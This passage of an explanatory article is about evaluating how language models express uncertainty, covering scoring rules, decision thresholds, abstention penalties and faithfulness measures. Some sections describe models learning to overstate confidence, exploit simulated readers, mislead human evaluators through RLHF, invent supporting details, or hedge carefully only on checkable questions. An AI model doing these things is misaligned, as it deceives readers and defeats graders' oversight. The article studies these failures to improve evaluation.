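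For the five larger models, the two readers chose different answers in only 0.8% to 6.1% of cases and were almost equally accurate. For the three smaller models, the readers disagreed in 8.6% to 16.0% of cases, and the "rational" reader was 3 to 6 points more accurate. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can affect decisions.

The "rational" reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6% across the texts. It would have been the same for every text if they all contained the same information and the reader were truly rational. The weaker models may have dropped or distorted some claims, so that the information varied, or the reader may have responded irrationally to wording or to a wrong recommendation. Either way, the reader's score can't serve as the rational benchmark. The "biased" reader also did slightly better than the "rational" one on two models' texts, which could happen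 only by chance if the benchmark were valid.

A separate check by Cheng and colleagues raises more doubts. They wrote 60 simplified problems with neutral and biased framings and had language models judge whether each reader showed the bias in question. The models judged that the "rational" reader showed it in 69% to 87% of cases, depending on the framing, and most often with the neutral text.

Neutral rewriting can also remove information. One original claim described a symptom as "pathognomonic" for ALS, meaning that the symptom alone establishes the diagnosis. The neutral version called it "characteristic", which changed the claim's meaning as well as its tone. If the stronger word was justified, a doctor lost useful evidence, and if it wasn't, the rewriting corrected an error.

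When the models chose their own content, disagreement between the two readers rose from 1.1% to 9.9% for GPT-5.1, and from 0.8% to 11.6% for Gemini. For strong models, what they include seems to matter more than how they phrase it. Cheng and colleagues describe such simulations as screening tools that don't replace tests with people.

A more convincing human test would randomly assign people to different wordings of the same claims and have them make decisions with known payoffs. Steyvers and colleagues came closer by having models rewrite the same explanations in a more or less confident tone, but they measured belief in the answer, not the payoff from a decision.

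### The same evidence, with and without its uncertainty

Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, ran a better-controlled comparison on a related question. They gave language models written evidence about an image, such as the features of a bird, and asked what the image showed. Half the prompts also stated how certain the source was about each piece of evidence, but the prompts were otherwise identical.

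The information about uncertainty came from a different source for each of the three sets of images. For birds, human annotators had marked each feature as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". For scenes such as parks and supermarkets, an image model had scored how well each description matched. For skin lesions, the confidence levels came from specialized classifiers.

Adding the uncertainty raised the macro-F1 of all three language models on every set. Macro-F1 combines missed and false identifications and gives each category equal weight. The largest gains were 7.84 points for birds, 26.18 for scenes and 9.10 for skin lesions, and the smallest was 0.25, for one model on skin lesions. Models that also received the image gained less, at most about 2 points on birds.

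In another test on scenes, Chatterjee and colleagues attached the certainty scores to the wrong evidence. Correctly matched scores beat mismatched ones by 14 to 20 points, so the benefit depended on which evidence each score described. Adding signs of doubt at random would not have produced it.

This experiment shows how much a gain can depend on the reader. On the scenes, all three language models received the same evidence and certainty scores, so the value of these to an ideal reader was the same. With the scores, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 86.5 to 92.4 points, while Qwen3 32B improved from 60.7 to 86.8. Qwen3 had made much poorer use of the unmarked evidence, so the scores probably helped it interpret that evidence as well as giving it new information. Because the experiment changes the information, it doesn't test wording alone. It also doesn't show how people would use the scores.

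## How much does the grade depend on the decision assumed?

At L = 3, an ideal reader averages 0.30 more per answer with the graded style than with the blanket hedge. At L = 1, readers of both styles average 0.40. At L = 10, the threshold for acting is about 91%, and even the stronger half, at 90%, isn't reliable enough to act on, so readers of both styles do nothing and score zero.

The graded style's advantage over the blanket hedge begins just above L = 1, peaks at 0.33 when L is 2⅓, and disappears at L = 9. A grader who chose L = 1 or L = 10 would conclude that grading the hedges adds nothing. No choice of L makes the graded style score lower than the blanket hedge, but for other pairs of styles, the choice can change which one scores higher.

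### A ranking that reverses

Suppose two more styles are each right 70% of the time, and readers' beliefs match the true frequencies in both.

- Style X marks 20% of its answers as certain, and all of these are right. The rest are right 62.5% of the time.
- Style Y marks 20% of its answers as doubtful, and only 10% of these are right. The rest are right 85% of the time.

The table shows the average payoff per answer for readers who act whenever their belief is above the threshold.

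| Loss from an error (L) | Threshold | Blanket hedge | Graded | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 83% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

At L = 1, Y's warnings stop readers from acting on answers that are nearly always wrong, while X's readers act on every answer, so its marks make no difference. At L = 10, readers need to be nearly certain before they act, and only X provides that certainty. The ranking of the two styles reverses at L = 4, where the threshold for acting is 80%.

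The usual summary scores don't show this. Y has the better Brier score (0.12 against 0.1875), log score (0.40 against 0.53) and AUROC (0.79 against 0.64), and both styles have a calibration error of zero. A grader who relied on these numbers would choose Y for everyone, including the readers at L = 10, who would earn nothing from it.

### A scoring rule is a mixture of decisions

The Brier score favours Y because of the decisions it implicitly covers. To see which ones, divide the payoffs by 1 + L, so that acting on a right answer gains 1 − t and acting on a wrong one loses t, where t is the threshold. Compared with someone who knows the truth, a reader with belief p then loses

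t by acting on a wrong answer (when p > t), and

1 − t by not acting on a right answer (when p ≤ t).

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes/no event is a weighted average of these losses over all thresholds:

score = ∫ w(t) × (loss at threshold t) dt.

The weights w(t) can't be negative, and their overall scale doesn't affect rankings. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares the result to the Fourier transform, which represents complicated functions as combinations of simple waves.

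For the Brier score, w(t) = 2 at every threshold. A reader who is 70% sure of a wrong answer acts on it at every threshold from 0 to 70%, and the weighted losses add up to 0.7² = 0.49, the Brier score for that answer. The earlier argument that the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is an average over readers with evenly spread thresholds is a case of the same theorem. For the log score, w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)). This is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%, so the log score gives much more weight to readers who need near certainty before they act.

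*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold, so it treats 51% and 99% alike. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines one source's 30% and another's 80% using various formulas, which give results from 55% to 86%. A reader at L = 1 would act on either of those two results, but a reader at L = 3 would act only on the higher one. AUROC also has hidden weights. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cites a proof that, for calibrated forecasts, AUROC averages over costs in a way the paper calls undesirable.

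Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing weights. Equal weights give half the total to thresholds below 50%, where an error loses less than a success gains, and only a fifth to thresholds above 80%, where X is better. Dividing by 1 + L also shrinks payoffs most for the readers with the most to lose. X's lead at L = 10 falls from 0.20 to 0.018, while Y's lead at L = 1 falls only from 0.16 to 0.08. For X to win overall, a rule would have to weight each threshold above 80% more than twelve times as heavily as each one below, though such a rule would still be proper.

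Conversely, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that almost any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were right. A grade based on an ideal reader's payoff is thus a scoring rule with most of its weights set to zero.

### When one text is better for every decision

Nobody has to choose weights if one text is at least as good as another at every threshold. The mathematician David Blackwell described when this happens in work from the early 1950s. For calibrated forecasts, the test uses the function

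S(t) = the average of max(t − p, 0),

which measures how far forecasts fall below t, counting those above t as zero. One set of forecasts is at least as good for every decision if and only if its S(t) is at least as high at every t. With the payoffs scaled as before, a reader who acts only above t earns the average of max(p − t, 0), which equals the average forecast minus t plus S(t). If two styles present answers with the same accuracy, the average forecast is the same, so any difference in payoff is a difference in S(t).

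At t = 75%, S is 0.125 for the graded style and 0.05 for the blanket hedge. Multiplying the difference by 1 + L = 4 recovers the 0.30. The graded style passes the test against the blanket hedge at every threshold, because a reader of the graded text could always ignore which half an answer belongs to. Neither X nor Y passes it against the other, since S is higher for Y at 50% and for X at 91%.

The conflict between X and Y can disappear if a model has the information behind both. Suppose the model can recognize the 20% of answers that are certain and the 20% that are doubtful, and the remaining 60% are right 80% of the time. A style with all three levels earns 0.56 at L = 1 and 0.20 at L = 10, and it matches the better of X and Y at every threshold in between. X and Y each merge two of these levels. Many such conflicts may therefore come from too few levels of hedging, although a third level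 helps only if the model can tell the answers apart and readers notice the difference.

Blackwell's test doesn't show how large an advantage is, and it requires calibrated forecasts, which real readers seldom have. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) removes both limitations for yes/no questions. Its informativeness gap is the largest payoff advantage that one forecaster offers over another in any decision where no action's payoff varies by more than 1 between the two outcomes. For calibrated forecasts, the gap is twice the largest difference in S(t). The gap is 0.21 for Y over X, at a threshold of 62.5%, and 0.06 for X over Y, at 85%.

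For miscalibrated forecasts, Feng and colleagues correct S(t) by adding the sum of (p − true frequency) over all forecasts up to t, divided by the number of forecasts. Calibration Decision Loss is the special case that compares a forecaster with a corrected version of itself. In the running example, the gap for the blanket hedge over the plain style is 0.50, and the reverse gap is 0. The blanket hedge is therefore at least as good as the plain style for every decision, even though it is less informative than every other calibrated style.

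Feng and colleagues tested four language models on weather and Bitcoin forecasts. On one rain question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252), while Qwen had a slightly better calibration error (0.358 against 0.365). Gemini's largest advantage over Qwen was 0.215, at a threshold of 65%, and Qwen's largest advantage over Gemini was 0.082, at 23%. Feng and colleagues conclude that Gemini does better on the measure. That conclusion is reasonable if nothing is known about the users, but someone whose threshold is 23% should choose Qwen.

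Clear conflicts were less common than the theory allows. In more than 80% of 60 comparisons, at least one model was never worse than the other by more than 0.05. But the measure only compares models with each other, so a winner can still be a poor forecaster. On one Bitcoin question, it separated Gemini from GPT-4o mini, although both had a Brier score of about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

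### Which question the reader asks

All these comparisons assume that the grader knows the reader's question. A summary of a medicine may state the dose with appropriate confidence but leave out its interactions with other drugs. It would do well on a test about doses and badly on one about interactions, and changing the threshold in the dose test would not reveal the omission.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured how much accuracy drops when a model must write a message before the question is known. One language model held a table of 16 or 64 yes/no service decisions, and another had to look up one of them. Messages could be no longer than 64 tokens (word fragments). The second model answered correctly in 74 of 100 cases when the first had to write without knowing which entry mattered, and in all 100 when the second could ask first.

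Lack of space caused the difference. With a compact code, the whole table fitted into the message, and all 50 sampled cases were right with no question asked first. But including everything can burden the reader. When sent a full table of 1,024 entries, the reader answered 22 of 25 cases correctly and needed a larger allowance for reasoning to get all 25. The same trade-off applies when an AI answers a person, and a grader who tests only one question can't see what the writer gave up to answer it.

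A probability can also leave out facts that readers need. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one model is told which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another is told which one was delivered. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. Combining these reports doesn't help a reader determine whether they match, but combining the connectors' names would. Similarly, a text optimized by a developer for readers' forecasts on one question could omit facts that readers need to combine with their own.

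### Grading market reports by trades

In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) graded texts by readers' choices in a setting with real outcomes, the Taiwanese stock market. Three experienced investors and three language models read market digests from a 30-day period and chose stocks to buy or sell. Journalists wrote some of the digests and GPT-4o wrote the others. GPT-4o's digests covered either stocks that stood out in market data, such as the most volatile and most traded, or stocks the journalists had mentioned.

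A purchase counted as correct if the stock rose by more than 0.55%, and a sale if it fell by more than 0.50%. The outcome was the same day's closing price for morning digests and the next day's opening price for closing reports. The table shows the share of correct trades, averaged over the three investors or the three models.

| Digest | Morning: people | Morning: models | Closing: people | Closing: models |
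|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 36.9% | 42.0% | 46.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o, stocks from market data | 45.8% | 45.2% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, journalists' stocks | 45.7% | 44.5% | 54.8% | 57.8% |

The models did best with the journalists' closing reports and the people did worst with them, so the ranking of the reports depended on the reader. But the evidence is weak. One investor was right 75% of the time with the closing reports, which raised the people's average, while the other two were right 49% of the time. Stocks also tend to rise and fall together, so many trades on 30 days provide less evidence than the same number of independent trades would. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because a sample digest describes events from mid-2020 and a model trained later could have known how prices moved.

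The cut-offs replace profit and loss with a different payoff function. A purchase that gains 0.5% counts as an error, just like one that loses 5%. Someone who makes six purchases that each gain 0.6% and four that each lose 5% is 60% accurate but loses an average of 1.64% per trade. The cut-offs can also favour digests about volatile stocks, which GPT-4o's first method was designed to select. If a stock moves past a cut-off on 90% of days, equally often up and down, a random guess is right 45% of the time, compared with 30% for a calmer stock that does so on 60% of days. Some of the improvement from that method could therefore come from the choice of stocks rather than better information about their direction.

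The grade also depends on the investment horizon. A report that correctly identifies a company's long-term problems gets no credit if the price doesn't fall by the next morning. Huang and colleagues sensibly chose short horizons to limit the influence of other events, but the grade therefore applies to day traders. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to longer investments and that accuracy doesn't account for risk.

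In an earlier experiment by Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (*Beyond Turing Test*, 2024), five financial experts and eight students read a neutral summary of an earnings call and predicted the company's share price three days ahead. They then reconsidered after reading a one-sided analysis, and accuracy fell from about 61% to 45% in both groups. The researchers had selected analyses that changed a forecasting program's decision, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how ordinary reports affect accuracy. GPT-4's analyses changed students' decisions more often than professional analysts' reports did (31% against 25%), but changed experts' decisions less often (25% against 28%). A grader who counted changed decisions would therefore rank the writers differently for the two groups, and would give credit for changes that made people less accurate.

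### Reporting results across thresholds

The simplest remedy is to report the payoff at many thresholds instead of one, as in the table for X and Y. Readers who know how much an error would harm them can then look up the result for their own case. This requires readers' forecasts, not just their choices, and it assumes that readers act on the forecasts they report.

Results at high thresholds need much more data to be reliable. If one of X's 20 certain answers had been wrong, its payoff at L = 10 would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.09. A grader should therefore show the uncertainty at each threshold, because with too little data, differences at high thresholds will mostly reflect a few lucky or unlucky answers.

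### Averaging over a stated population

A developer needs a single winner for training or for choosing a model, and a table of thresholds doesn't provide one. The developer can instead average the grade over the people expected to use the text. This makes the weights explicit, but it requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

If some readers face L = 1 and the rest face L = 10, the ranking depends on how their payoffs are scaled as well as on the share of each kind of reader. When a success is worth 1 to everyone, X is better on average if more than 44% of readers face L = 10. That threshold rises to 81% if the grader divides each reader's payoffs by 1 + L, as the Brier score implicitly does. It falls to 7% if the readers at L = 10 have ten times as much at stake, so that a success gains them 10 and an error loses them 100.

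People's choices don't reveal these stakes. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system in Wisconsin schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. Several loss functions would justify the same three categories, and the forecasts may correctly predict the losses from sorting pupils wrongly under one of these functions but not under another.

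A grade based on a short list of typical users also misses some errors in confidence. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) builds a scoring rule for people who check possible answers one after another, using a stated distribution of the costs of checking. With finitely many costs, the rule is generally proper but not strictly proper, because the score changes only when a forecast crosses one of a few thresholds. In the example with L = 1 and L = 10, a reader who should be 85% sure gets the same score at 55%. A developer who trains on such a grade should spread the costs over a continuous range.

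In medicine, the seriousness of an error may be better known than how common the disease is. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* therefore fixes the relative seriousness of errors and averages over how common the disease might be. This seems a good approach when clinicians can agree on how serious the errors are, but there is no equivalent group to ask about a general chatbot's errors.

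### Stating the penalty in advance

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model the penalty for an error before it answers. Several exams state such a penalty, including India's JEE and, formerly, the American SAT. The paper argues that stating the threshold may allow a single model to be best at every threshold, whereas otherwise no model is best in general unless it is always right. For example, a model given L could write like Y at L = 1 and like X at L = 10, as long as it had the information for both.

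This works only if models respond to the penalty, and in most tests they have responded badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty made "I don't know" the better choice. Kalai and colleagues, who made the proposal, later tested four frontier models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that these models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

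Moon's own tests on small open models show that the wording of the instructions can matter much more than the penalty. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate of 12 model versions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, though abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Telling the models how likely their answer was to be right barely helped them apply the threshold. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the stated rule.

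Training can improve this. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found a reason an earlier attempt failed. A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the size of the penalty cancels out, so the right answers count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1 whether the stated penalty is 1 or 9.

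He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled the rewards down until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, the same payoffs as in Schervish's theorem. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, but at 90% it still fell short. With a penalty of 9, answers that are right 81% of the time lose an average of 0.90 each, so the model would have scored better by abstaining throughout. (These accuracies are averages over eight sets of questions, so the loss is approximate.)

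Stating the penalty is most useful in a conversation with one person who can say how harmful an error would be. A report with many readers can't include an answer for some and omit it for others, so its hedges need to be precise enough for each reader to apply their own threshold.

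## Can a misleading answer earn a good score?

Some readers discount what an AI tells them, and a false statement can leave such a reader with more accurate beliefs than a true one. Suppose a reader moves only halfway from 50% to whatever probability the AI states, so "90%" produces a belief of 70%. A model is 70% sure of an answer, and answers like it are right 70% of the time. If the model states 70%, the reader believes 60%, and the reader's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 + (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.22. If it states 90%, the reader believes 70% and the expected score is 0.21. Training the model to improve this reader's score would therefore train it to overstate its confidence.

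Exaggeration can't fully correct for this reader's discounting, because the reader never believes anything above 75%. The model would have to say "100%" both for answers with an 80% chance of being right and for answers with a 99% chance, so the reader couldn't tell them apart. Exaggeration also harms a reader who takes "90%" literally, worsening the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. If some readers are literal and the rest discount by half, "90%" gives a better average score than "70%" only when more than 80% of all readers discount.

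### Does exaggeration help real readers?

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a correction of this kind. They used prospect theory, an account of choice under risk in which people give too little weight to high probabilities and too much to low ones. Under the curve they used, people weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79%. They therefore displayed a calibrated 70% as a number above 80%.

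In one experiment, 150 people saw a rain forecast and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan. Calibrating the predictions had little effect on how closely people's ratings followed them. Adding the correction made the ratings follow the predictions significantly more closely but didn't change people's stated trust.

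A closer match shows that the numbers had more influence, but people may not have made better decisions. The curve also describes how people weigh a probability when they choose. Someone can believe an outcome is 90% likely and still act as if it were 79% likely. For that person, the correction could improve the choice but make the belief less accurate.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether exaggerating an AI's confidence helps. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, improved people's final predictions in four tasks by presenting an AI as more confident than it was. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that an overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice, an underconfident one led them to reject correct advice, and both worsened the outcome. These results are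 compatible if people gave the advice too little weight in the first study but not in the second.

The best distortion may also depend on when the grader measures the effect. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed possible signs of cancer. Partway through, they saw predictions from a model that was about 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw corrected, more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category.

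Later, without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error in Murphy's sense fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These people had learned to be less certain in general, but there was no clear sign that they had learned which cells were harder to judge. Understating the model's confidence therefore improved people's calibration after the AI was gone, whereas overstating it had helped Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants while they had the advice. The test took place in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

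### Effect or honesty?

One position is that a grader should judge communication by its effect on the reader. Band and colleagues' definition of linguistic calibration fits this position because it depends on the reader's forecasts. By this standard, "90%" is the right way to convey 70% to the reader who discounts by half. The rival position is that a speaker should report its own confidence, which makes "90%" false whatever the reader concludes from it.

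The second position has practical advantages. A text often reaches readers the writer didn't anticipate, who may each discount it differently. Readers can also check an honest number against the model's record. If answers stated at 70% are right 70% of the time, readers have a reason to stop discounting, whereas stating those same answers at 90% would give them a reason to continue. But honesty is harder to define for words than for numbers, because a writer who chooses "likely" has to consider what readers will take it to mean.

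*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes a compromise in which the model's calibrated probability remains available and any altered signal is labelled, because its results do "not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". In the opening example, the model could state 70% and add how accurate it has been at that level. If this persuaded the reader to stop discounting that figure, the honest answer would also score 0.21. A grader should test such an alternative before concluding that exaggeration is necessary.

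### Measuring faithfulness to the model's confidence

Researchers call the match between a model's wording and its own confidence faithfulness. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure it by asking a model the same question repeatedly. The model's confidence in a claim, C, is the share of these sampled answers that don't contradict it. A language model then estimates how certain the claim sounds, D, using typical human readings of each hedge. The faithfulness of an answer is

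1 − the average of |D − C| over its claims.

A model that is 70% confident in an answer but states 90% scores 0.8 for that answer. For the overall grade, Eikema and colleagues group answers by the model's confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, and one whose stated confidence always matches its actual confidence gets 1.

Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on questions about little-known facts, and 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty. Eikema and colleagues then trained the models on their own sampled answers, adding hedges to match how consistent the samples were. This training required no answer key, and the best version of it raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79.

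A model could also have its own meaning for each hedge. If it used "perhaps" only when it was quite confident, readers could learn this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such meanings in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge and tested how well this predicted its confidence on other questions. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and 0.12 to 0.29 on other sets.

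Most models' hedges seemed to stay in a fairly consistent order, but this was partly because sentences without a hedge counted as a category. Without that category, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So a reader who learned what a model's hedges mean on one kind of question couldn't rely on those meanings for another.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same formula to each step of a model's reasoning, because confidence can change along the way.

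The two standards favour the same statement when the model's confidence matches its accuracy and the reader takes the wording at face value. Scores on both can also improve together. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a signal inside models that tracks their accuracy but is not reflected in their stated confidence. Adjusting the output to match this signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. The rewriting system by Yeh and colleagues also improved both faithfulness and calibration.

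Conveying the model's confidence faithfully can conflict with giving the reader accurate beliefs when the model is consistently wrong. If the model names the same wrong film director in every sample, a faithful answer expresses certainty, and a reader who believes it gets a very poor score. Measuring faithfulness therefore can't replace comparing the reader's beliefs with the truth.

### Exploiting a simulated reader

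A model trained on a simulated reader's forecasts can learn to exploit that reader's errors. For example, it might write a paragraph that vaguely lists five possible answers. A simulated reader that can identify the right one from its own training would give it most of the probability. The text would then earn a high reward, even though a person who didn't already know the answer would have to guess.

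Band and colleagues guarded against this by including penalties in the reward and by choosing the final version of the model with Claude instead of the surrogate reader used in training. Claude's readings should have exposed a version that had only learned the surrogate's quirks. In the tests, a paragraph that gave no answer counted as wrong with 100% confidence, so the model couldn't improve its score by avoiding the question.

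The surrogate had learned from Claude, so if Claude misread a certain kind of hedge, the surrogate could inherit the error, and using Claude to choose the final version wouldn't reveal it. Human readers could notice the error, but Band and colleagues had selected theirs partly for giving the expected literal readings.

The best remedy is a test on human readers whose responses weren't used to build the simulation. The difference between their score and the simulated one shows how far the simulation can be trusted. For example, HD-RL's test on people showed that its simulator had been too optimistic.

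In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect reward also taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, had fewer side effects. With these rewards, the models' explanations of their answers were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to choose "unsure", but on programming tasks evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

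A proper score for readers' forecasts also depends on the truth, so persuading a reader of a wrong answer lowers the reward. This protection covers only the question the grader asks. In one of Band and colleagues' samples, about the gene most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, the text gives 70% to the right gene, HEXA, and 30% to another, GAA, so a reader who adopts these numbers scores fairly well. But the text also names the wrong enzyme for GAA, which doesn't affect the score. A grader can catch such errors by checking each claim in the text, as Band and colleagues did for biographies, and can report the result next to the reader's score.

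### Tone and detail

The models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained learned to influence listeners with more than hedges. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the original Mistral answered December, with the explanation that it remembered reading about the event in school. The LACIE version also answered December, with the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." and a stated confidence of 100%.

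Neither remark is evidence about the date. "Duh" can still be informative if the model uses it mostly when it is right, because readers can then learn to trust it. But if the model takes the same tone when it is wrong about an unfamiliar subject, readers may feel foolish for checking. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may be annoyed or put off when a model stresses how obvious a question is.

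LACIE's training ranked responses only by whether the final answer was right and whether the listener accepted it. A right answer supported by an invented memory therefore ranked as high as one supported by a true fact if the listener accepted both. A grader can detect this by checking the supporting details as well as the answer. The grader can also show other readers the same answer in plain wording to measure how much of readers' confidence comes from presentation.

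LACIE training also helped on at least one new set of questions, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A judge model rated 55% of the LACIE version's answers as truthful, compared with 27% for the original and 39% for a version trained only to prefer right answers. Some of the gain came from answering less often, since the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%.

### Senders with their own interests

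The company behind an AI may also want readers to take a particular action, such as buying a product. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) analyses a sender who knows the true chances and must keep the calibration error (ECE) within a fixed limit. The reader takes each prediction at face value and chooses the best action for it. When the sender's gain depends only on that action, the sender's best strategy can be to overstate high chances, understate low ones and report those in the middle accurately. Ordinary neural networks show a similar pattern, so finding it doesn't prove that a sender is manipulating readers.

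A sender can influence readers even with perfect calibration. Suppose half of a shop assistant's recommendations have a 30% chance of suiting the customer and half have a 90% chance. A good purchase gains the customer 1 and a bad one loses 3, so customers need a 75% chance to buy. (As in Feng and Tang's model, they do what the sender wants when the choice is a tie.)

| The assistant's strategy | Customers buy | ECE | Brier score | Customers' average payoff |
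|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 30% or 90% honestly | 50% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| States 75% for all the good recommendations and a third of the weak ones | 67% | 0 | 0.195 | 0 |
| States 75% for all the good recommendations and 56% of the weak ones | 78% | 0.05 | 0.218 | −0.20 |

In the second row, exactly 75% of the recommendations stated at 75% are suitable, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated. But it has hidden the difference between good and weak recommendations, as the blanket hedge does, and customers gain nothing. In the third row, a small calibration error lets the assistant sell even more, and customers lose money.

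Requiring perfect calibration isn't always best for the reader. In one of Feng and Tang's constructed examples, a sender held to perfect calibration merges some certain cases with less certain ones, so the reader misses a valuable opportunity. With an allowed error of 0.05, the sender gains more by distorting other predictions and reports the certain cases accurately, so the reader is better off. With any larger allowance, some of the "certain" predictions become false, and acting on them in this example brings an infinite loss.

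The Brier score detects both distortions in the shop example, while ECE misses the first. It also helps to test decisions that the sender didn't plan for. If a bad purchase lost 5, customers would need about an 83% chance that a purchase was good before buying. With honest numbers, they would still buy the good recommendations and average 0.20, but with either distorted strategy they would buy nothing. A grader should also test a trained model on new questions, since the developer may have tuned the model's hedges to the familiar ones.

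### Questions without a known answer

Any score based on readers' accuracy requires questions whose answers are known or become known later. A grader can check a date immediately and a rain forecast the next day, but nobody may ever learn whether a different treatment would have worked better for a particular patient. An average over checkable questions is weak evidence about such cases if the model expresses confidence differently in them. A model could express confidence carefully on questions that will be checked and exaggerate it on the rest.

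Faithfulness is useful here because it compares the text with the model's other answers, so it doesn't require an answer key. It could show that a model sounds certain about a treatment while its repeated answers conflict, but it couldn't show which answer is right.
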